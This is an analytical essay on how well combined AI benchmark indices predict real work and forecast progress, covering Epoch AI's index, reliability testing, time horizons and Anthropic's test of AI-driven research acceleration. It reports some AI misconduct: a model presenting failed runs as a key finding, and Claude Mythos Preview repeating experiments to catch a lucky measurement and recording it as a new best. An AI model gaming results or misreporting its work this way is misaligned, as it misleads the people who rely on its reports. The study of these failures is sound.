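These tasks are far from a random sample, though 5% would be plenty if they were. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and maths occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor supplies expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that tests are missing. Mercor also counts only public, unsaturated benchmarks in which models act as agents. Even so, an index built from these benchmarks would reveal much more about how well models do programmers' work than about how well they do nurses' work.

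### Most benchmarks come with little evidence

Benchmark designers could support their scores by checking them against something outside the test. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for such support. According to Zhu, they found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

The first figure is probably generous, because it counts any evidence, however weak. A benchmark with no published evidence could still be good, but its users would have to take that on trust.

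Combining benchmarks fixes only some of these problems. If one test happens to favour a model and another happens to count against it, the errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the tests share remain. If every benchmark gives models complete instructions, for example, the average will overstate how well they handle a manager's vague request, however many benchmarks it includes.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, found a shared error of this kind within single benchmarks. They gave seven open models, each with at most 7 billion parameters, eight sets of questions in the original wording and in many reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score, with differences of up to 15 percentage points. They explain that benchmark writers tend to phrase all their questions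 in a similar style, which suits some models better than others. Adding more questions in the same style would make the score more precise but not more accurate. Jo and Wilson found the same kind of bias in OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has compared models on its own staff's work as well as on its index. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how six models did on tasks the organization does regularly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), there were 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

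Hong and colleagues graded the models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, meaning that their work met 65% of the items on the grading list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had similar ECI scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 169 to 166, but the two tied on real work.

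Hand grading is slow, but an AI grader might have missed the faults that mattered, because in the November results the models ranked their own output above better work by people.

The study is too small to show that Fable 5.2 is generally the better worker. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. With only one attempt per task, the study also can't show how much of a result was luck. Epoch AI chose the tasks, wrote the standards and graded the work, so the results reflect what one research organization wants from its staff.

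The finding that no model met the standard may also partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes sense for tracking progress, but if evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that people would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report, even if it met many of the other requirements.

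### Different kinds of work give different rankings

Another test of professional work puts the two companies' models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks but found it weak at software engineering. GDPx's designers chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, finance and law, and left out government and real estate. Epoch AI's tasks involve much more graphic design and research planning, so both rankings could be right.

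This fits an earlier pattern in the ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A software company that chose by general score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

A benchmark that imitates office work can miss large differences too. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on 657 jobs in simulated business apps such as Gmail and Slack, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 practically tied. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether AI has completed real freelance projects as well as a paid professional. Fable 5's success rate there was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

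| Models | Nearly the same | Clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | ECI: roughly level | Epoch AI's own work: 82% and 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | AutomationBench-AA: 48.6% and 48.5% | Remote Labor Index: 15.8% and 8.3% |

The freelance projects include architecture, animation and audio, which have little in common with updating a customer database. The Remote Labor Index also counts only finished work that a client would accept, while Epoch AI gives partial credit. If a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why the stricter standard can produce much lower scores even when a model does most of each job well.

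None of this means that combined scores are useless for predicting work. In October, the open-weight models struggled even with Epoch AI's well-defined tasks, while the best closed models did fairly well on them. The index got that broad difference right. It is much harder to predict the order of models that are already close together. If r is the correlation between an index and performance at work across all models, the correlation within a narrower group is

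r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of index scores in the group divided by the spread among all models. The formula assumes that work performance varies equally around the trend in both cases. With a correlation of 0.9 overall and a group that has a fifth of the full spread, r′ is only about 0.38. An index could therefore be excellent at separating old models from new ones and still be a poor guide for a company choosing between this month's best two.

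### Would tests of particular jobs predict better?

An alternative is to test models on the occupation in question. Wan and colleagues (2026) did this and checked the results against GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes some of these tasks. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that it has to find online. In another, it writes up an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports and a set of images.

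Zhu, Wan and colleagues compared their occupation tests with general benchmarks one at a time, to see which ranked ten models in an order closer to GDPval's. The occupation tests came closer or tied in most comparisons.

This is modest support for specialized tests. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, so many of the wins could be luck, and a tie doesn't justify paying for a new test. The comparison also covered only single benchmarks. A combined index might have predicted GDPval better than any one general benchmark, and so might an average of the occupation tests. Zhu also found that several factor scores predict economic benchmarks slightly better than one average does, which suggests that more detailed scores have only a small advantage.

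GDPval is a benchmark, so a test that accurately predicts GDPval scores may be less accurate at predicting performance on real work. In the insurance example, someone has already decided what the report is for and gathered the evidence. These steps are often the difficult part of a job, and Epoch AI found that models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgement. For an employer, the most informative study would compare models' scores on general indices and occupation tests with how often staff had to correct the models' work over several months.

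### Why best results hide unreliability

Employers also care about how often a model fails on tasks it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

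The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of score differ. Model P always gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right and the other three wrong. Model Q has a 97% chance of getting each question right on each attempt.

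| How evaluators score four tries | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single tries | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Right every time | 97% | 89% |

P and Q have the same average score, but Q has the higher best-case score. P is still much easier to work with, because its user can learn which three questions not to give it, while Q could fail on any question. Averaging best-case scores over more benchmarks does not remove this bias towards models like Q.

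A best-case score can hide large differences between models. Under Kelly and colleagues' most lenient rule, which gave credit if a model succeeded in any of several attempts, twelve representative models all scored between 98.5% and 100%. Under the strict rule, the same twelve ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The ECI partly shares this weakness because it keeps only a model's highest result on each benchmark.

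Small failure rates matter most in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake about 67% of the time. A model with 99.5% accuracy per step will do so about 90% of the time. On an ordinary benchmark the two models would be 1.5 points apart, which most readers would call a tie. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests.

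However, the questions are not typical of ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text. The results therefore matter less to a law firm that uses AI only to read contracts than to a warehouse that uses it to count stock. Because each question needs only one reply, the exam also doesn't test multi-step work, where unreliability does the most damage.

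### How scores rise without memorized answers

A combined score can overstate performance at work even if no model has seen the test questions. Developers can train for the kind of task in the test, publish only favourable benchmark results, or adjust the harness until the score goes up.

A developer could build its own imitations of Gmail and Slack and train a model on thousands of jobs like those in AutomationBench-AA. The model would then score higher on the benchmark even if none of the test tasks had leaked. It might also get better at office work, in which case the higher score would be deserved. The score would mislead only if people read it as evidence about other kinds of work, or if the model had learned behaviour that works in the simulated apps but fails in the real ones.

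Keeping questions private, as Zapier does for AutomationBench-AA, doesn't prevent this, because anyone can see what kind of job the benchmark involves. The best-supported remedy is to give every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that much of the apparent advantage of newer models disappeared after this training. Evaluators can't use this method on most of the leading models, because they aren't able to train them. The method also measures how good a model could become with practice, while most buyers want to know how good it is now.

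Testing models on new questions is a well-supported way to check for memorization. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorized the old ones. Epoch AI made a similar check with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old and much discussed online, and a sequel that came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel. Mantell and Stewart point out that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But if Astra had relied entirely on what it knew about the original,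 it should have done badly at the sequel.

Jo and Wilson suggest that rewording questions can also reduce the effect of memorization, since the new versions are less likely to be in a model's training data. Their experiments show that wording affects scores, but not how much of that effect comes from memorization.

Selective publication can make one model appear better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose the gap between their scores on any one benchmark varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten that favour its model most, the model will appear to lead by nearly 4 points on average, even though every published score is accurate. Developers can also choose between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena,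 a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

Independent testers who publish every result take away developers' choice of which results to report, so no experiment is needed to show that this defence works against selective reporting. But developers who know which benchmarks the tester uses can still train their models for them.

Harness tuning is harder to judge because a better harness can make a product more useful. When the Remote Labor Index began, the best AI completed 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, but it combined a newer model with a stronger harness, so the increase doesn't show how much the model alone improved. Clients can expect the full benefit if they use the model with that harness, but not if they use it in a basic chat window.

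Evaluators can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness by running old and new models in the same harness, and preferably in several, since Liu and Han found that no single harness suits every model. They also need to limit how long anyone may adjust a harness for a particular model, or the model whose developer spent the most time on its harness may score highest.

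## How well do combined scores forecast AI progress?

A single benchmark is a poor forecasting tool because it covers only a limited range of ability. GPT-2 was much more capable than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. The far stronger o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Between these extremes, the S-shaped curve makes steady progress look uneven. If the best model's ECI rose by 14 points a year, from 130 to 172, its expected scores on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles would be about 4%, 43%, 93% and almost 100%, so progress judged by those scores alone would seem to surge and then stop.

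Forecasters therefore want a scale with no ceiling, on which they can draw a line through many years of models.

### The 2025 projection and what happened next

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted such a line to the models that were the most capable at release. Their capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (2.65). Extending the line by three years gave a score of around 4.4 in October 2028.

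The ECI uses different units, but its two anchor models allow a conversion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The projected trend is then about 13 ECI points a year, and the projection for October 2028 is about 192. The conversion seems good enough for this purpose, because it puts o1 and GPT-4.5 within 2 points of their actual ECI scores.

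Epoch AI has since fitted a new line to the scores of the reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. This line rises 14 points a year. The table compares both lines with the best score at the time.

| Date | 2025 projection, converted to ECI | Epoch AI's newer trend line | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 154 | 155 | 155 |
| 9 June 2026 | 161 | 162 | 162 |
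| 13 August 2026 | 163 | 164 | 162 |
| 23 October 2026 | 166 | 167 | 169 |
| 9 November 2026 | 166 | 168 | 174 |

For most of its first year, the projection was within 3 points of the best score. Then Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a level that the newer trend line doesn't reach until April 2027. Progress could now slow by about a third and still meet the projection for October 2028.

One model can easily change how fast progress appears to be. In August the best score was slightly below both lines, and a forecaster might have suspected a slowdown. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model in mid-November ran from 164.5 to 174.1, a range equal to about eight months of progress. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it. In Epoch AI's November newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart call the score notable but "just one data point", and add that the ECI's new statistical method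 had just moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average. A change of that size is enough to determine whether Fable 5.2 falls inside the interval.

### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested how well their method would have forecast progress a year earlier. They fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because OpenAI released the first reasoning models later that month, and every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model. The researchers chose the date because it was the worst possible moment to make a forecast, so the small error seems reassuring.

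But the size of the error depends on where the line begins. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, five models set records between March 2023 and the start of September 2024. A line through those five rises by only 2.3 points a year, largely because GPT-4 had the top score for about a year. Mantell and Stewart note that no later model has led for even a third as long. The line predicts a best score of 131 in August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150. Ho and colleagues' line must have been much steeper, probably because it included weaker models from before GPT-4.

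A forecaster in 2024 could have defended either starting point. Forecasts from the longer history were more accurate, but that history contained no information about reasoning models. These models happened to arrive when progress was slow, and they brought the average rate back up.

### From index points to hours of work

Because few people know what a score of 174 means, forecasters often convert index scores into time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues related their capability scores to these measurements with the formula

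time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

GPT-4, with a capability C of 1.60, gets just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5 gets about 3 hours. If C rises by 0.55 a year, the time horizon grows each year by a factor of

exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03) ≈ 7.6,

and it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 ≈ 4.1 months. Using the ends of the trend's confidence interval gives doubling times of 5.0 and 3.4 months. Epoch AI's own rule of thumb is similar. At the ECI's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

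To test the relationship, Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60% of the models METR had measured and used it to predict the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but with only about ten models, which makes a high figure easy to get by chance. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, so the combined score was a better predictor than most single tests.

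An R² of 0.85 can still mean large errors, because the scale is logarithmic. If models' time horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of 7, the predictions will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.

The formula produces larger errors for the distant future. A capability of 4.4 gives a time horizon of about 1,900 hours, or 48 forty-hour weeks. The paper's projection is 17 weeks, and a difference of less than 0.3 units in C would explain the gap. The paper's 95% interval is 2.6 to 30 weeks. Uncertainty about the yearly trend alone would produce a range that wide, so the interval apparently leaves out error in the formula and the chance that the trend changes.

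### Do the converted forecasts match reality?

METR's own measurements have risen faster than the formula predicts. METR estimated time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the formula gives only 3 hours and 6.5 hours from their ECI scores. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.5 held the record at the time. Within weeks, METR released its estimate for Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too low.

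The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks. The time horizon depends on a set of tasks that can saturate like any other, even though it was meant to make progress easier to interpret. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and said it was working to measure longer time horizons.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also discusses the growing difficulty of measurement. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecast based on automatically scored tasks could therefore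 be accurate for those tasks but too optimistic about research.

The length of a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

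This matters for Ho and colleagues' formula, which assumes that a given gain in capability always multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. By that formula, models from roughly Claude 2 to o1-mini were in the easy stretch. Their rapid gains may have made the formula too steep for longer tasks. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest the opposite, but two imprecise measurements aren't enough to be sure.

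These estimates differ most from data on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

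Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the work. A METR task has clear instructions and a definite check on the result, while a task at a company may depend on unwritten knowledge or on what a colleague meant. Staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, and may keep trying it on tasks near the limit of what it can do. Naam's comparison is therefore weak evidence that the index overstates performance on METR's tests, where the formula's predictions have so far been too low. It is much stronger evidence that "a time horizon of three weeks" does not mean "can do three weeks of an employee's work".

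### How fast is the need for computing power falling?

A forecast is more useful if it identifies the causes of progress, because they may change. Developers improve models partly by using more training compute, the total number of calculations in training, and partly by finding better algorithms and data, which get more out of each calculation. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these with the equation

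C = k ln F + b.

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute increases, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared the same algorithms and data. They had three suitable families of four models each, all made by Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 6 each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

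| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall every year. It is so wide because a low k raises the estimate in two ways. It means that extra compute explains less of the progress, so the method credits more of it to algorithms. The method then divides by k inside an exponential, which magnifies the result. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

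Even with more data from the same three families, the estimate would rest on an assumption the researchers couldn't test, that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, the true rate for the leading models could be quite different. The estimate also depends on which models define the frontier. Using those with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6 times a year to 9.

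The uncertainty matters most to anyone who expects spending on compute to level off. If training compute stayed fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (7 ECI points) under the central estimate, which is about half the recent pace. But the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units. At the low end, progress would slow sharply, and at the high end, a forecaster might not notice the slowdown for a year or two. Forecasters can't tell from the historical trend alone which rate is right, because compute and algorithms improved together.

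### Predicting a particular task

Many users care less about a model's general level than about when it will be able to do something specific. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to predict this from public benchmark scores, which they called observational scaling laws. Earlier scaling laws predicted a model's performance from its size or training compute, but developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. As Kearns describes, the new method replaced size with a summary of the scores themselves. It works roughly as follows:

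1. Reduce many models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few principal components.
2. Within each family of models, work out how those components rise with training compute.
3. Use weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve that relates the components to scores on the task of interest.
4. Read off the expected score of a stronger model.

The researchers used this to predict, from scores on simpler tests, how well GPT-4 and other models would do as agents, which work through tasks in several steps. The result was important because agent tasks are expensive to run, and because people had often described new abilities as appearing without warning. A score that stays near zero and then jumps can be predictable if the underlying components rise smoothly.

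Later work has been more cautious about predicting results on new benchmarks. Kearns argues that principal components fit the benchmarks used to calculate them too closely. But Kearns's model was not clearly better at predicting new tasks, and Zhu's factor scores were at best slightly better than a single average. The case for summarizing scores before predicting a new task is fairly strong, but there is little evidence about which summary is best.

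Very hard benchmarks are the most difficult to forecast. Suppose a model with an ECI of 170 scores 1% on a new test. If the test's slope is 0.2, a model that reaches the projected 192 in October 2028 should score about 45%. If the slope is 0.1, it should score about 8%. A forecaster could therefore predict general capability exactly and still not know whether models will be able to do the task. When scores on a benchmark depend heavily on skills that a single capability number doesn't capture, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own results may work better than forecasting from the index.

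### What a straight line assumes

A forecaster who extends a trend in the ECI assumes that a point will mean the same in 2028 as it does now. Epoch AI can revise both old scores and the scale's two anchors, but the forecaster can correct for this by saving a copy of the data and converting later scores to the old scale, as in the comparison above. It is harder to know whether a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale, since that depends partly on the choice of curve.

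The forecast also depends on the tests staying representative of what the forecaster cares about. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. The last two criteria could tilt the index towards the skills that developers are working on. If developers concentrated on programming and evaluators responded with harder programming tests, the index could keep rising by 14 points a year while progress in other fields slowed.

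Training aimed at benchmarks can also distort forecasts of how quickly one developer will catch up with another. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months at the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, they are further behind than the index implies.

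Finally, a straight line assumes that the causes of progress continue as before. A shortage of chips, power or money could slow the growth of training compute, while AI systems that help with research could speed up improvements in algorithms. Ho and colleagues call their own projection naive for this reason. Epoch AI's prediction intervals have the same limitation, because they are based on how far models have scattered around past trends and don't account for the chance of a new trend. They are a reasonable guide to the next few months, but extending them to 2028 and treating the result as a 90% range would be a mistake.

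### What is one point worth?

Even a perfect forecast of the index would not tell us what models could do at the higher score. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. Gains in usefulness often come at thresholds. Mantell and Stewart report that over six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat the game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The trend line rose by about 7 points in that period. Another 7 points can add very little at that difficulty, but could make a large difference at the hardest setting, where the best model wins 20% of games.

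Harm depends even more on circumstances outside the model. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, was six to seven months behind the closed models. In offline tests, it nevertheless built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome. The danger from a model at that level therefore depends partly on how quickly software companies deliver their fixes, and shortening the delay would reduce the danger without changing the model's score.

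## Can a combined score show that AI development is speeding up?

A straight trend line will predict future capability poorly if AI starts to speed up its own development. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so better AI could help them produce the next model sooner, and that model could help them even more. A combined score might show this feedback loop, because faster progress should make the score rise more steeply.

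### Looking for a bend in the line

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes a test for acceleration. The test fits one straight line to the scores of record-setting models before some date and another to the scores after it, using the date that gives the best fit. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 20, the ratio is 2. A ratio above a chosen threshold, which the paper sets at 2, counts as a sign of acceleration.

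To see how well this works, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI in which they knew how fast models improved. In a typical simulation, developers released 600 models over ten years, and each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. At some point the models began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. The researchers then tried to detect the change from the scores alone.

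With moderate noise in the data, the test took at most two to three months to detect a doubling of pace. It detected larger accelerations hardly any sooner. Noise mattered much more, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The test also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and that the test detects a real doubling 90% of the time. Out of 100 such cases, the test would give 18 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability of a real doubling from 20% to only about 37%.

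| False-alarm rate | Chance of a real doubling after an alarm | Chance of a real doubling if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

The test is therefore much better at ruling out a doubling than at confirming one. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

On real data, the test found a break in April 2024. The best models' capability had been rising by 0.352 units a year, and after that it rose by 0.689 a year, 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the threshold, so the test did not flag an acceleration, although the change was probably real. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

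The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, but the first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The test can evidently detect a change but get its date wrong. It also can't show whether an acceleration came from a new training method or from AI doing the research.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview

That distinction matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

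Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of automated research tasks, on the reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. By April 2026 that no longer worked. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reports that the model beat the best human performance on all of these tasks, as its immediate predecessors had done. (A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

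The card introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ordinary ECI scores. Outsiders can apply the method to public benchmarks but can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

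Anthropic intended the AECI as another way to rule out acceleration, because AI could not have sped up overall progress if that progress had not sped up. But the index bent upwards. Anthropic ran the slope test with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

| Position of the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
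| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the data. Anthropic released the new model only two months after Opus 4.6, so the later line depends almost entirely on that model and its release date. If Anthropic had waited two more months to release it, the later slope would have been about half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

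Ho and colleagues' error rates don't apply to this test either. Their simulations had dozens of models a year from the whole industry, while Anthropic used only its own record-setting models, fewer than ten in total. To check for false alarms, Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. The check is sensible, but Anthropic's card doesn't include how often the test gave a false alarm.

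The score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too narrow. If the benchmarks are a sample of all those Anthropic might have used, this method would make the intervals for a simple average only about half as wide as they should be.

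### Why Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons to think that AI had not doubled the rate of progress.

Anthropic says its most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic says this evidence is also the hardest to support in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other people have to take the claim on trust.

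Anthropic also argued that the slope reflects past development. Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, so any AI contribution to the jump must have come from earlier models. Anyone can assess this argument, because it depends on logic, not private data. It is correct about which models could have caused the jump, but it isn't very reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group, points out that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one.

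The third reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress speeds up less than productivity does. Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling its speed would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. It did not publish the calculation, so outsiders can only try to reconstruct it.

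Finally, Anthropic followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these cases. Anthropic also acknowledges that it looked only at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

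Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model rather than on any of these. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its harness. The card also gives examples of the model's failures. After optimizing a program, for instance, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best.

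Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It had designed the index to rule out a dangerous acceleration, but the index could not do so, and the company had to rely on judgement and private evidence instead.

### How much faster is research if staff are four times as productive?

Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's productivity calculation and offers its own, in two steps. In the first, the speed of AI research is

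R = L^0.55 × K^0.45,

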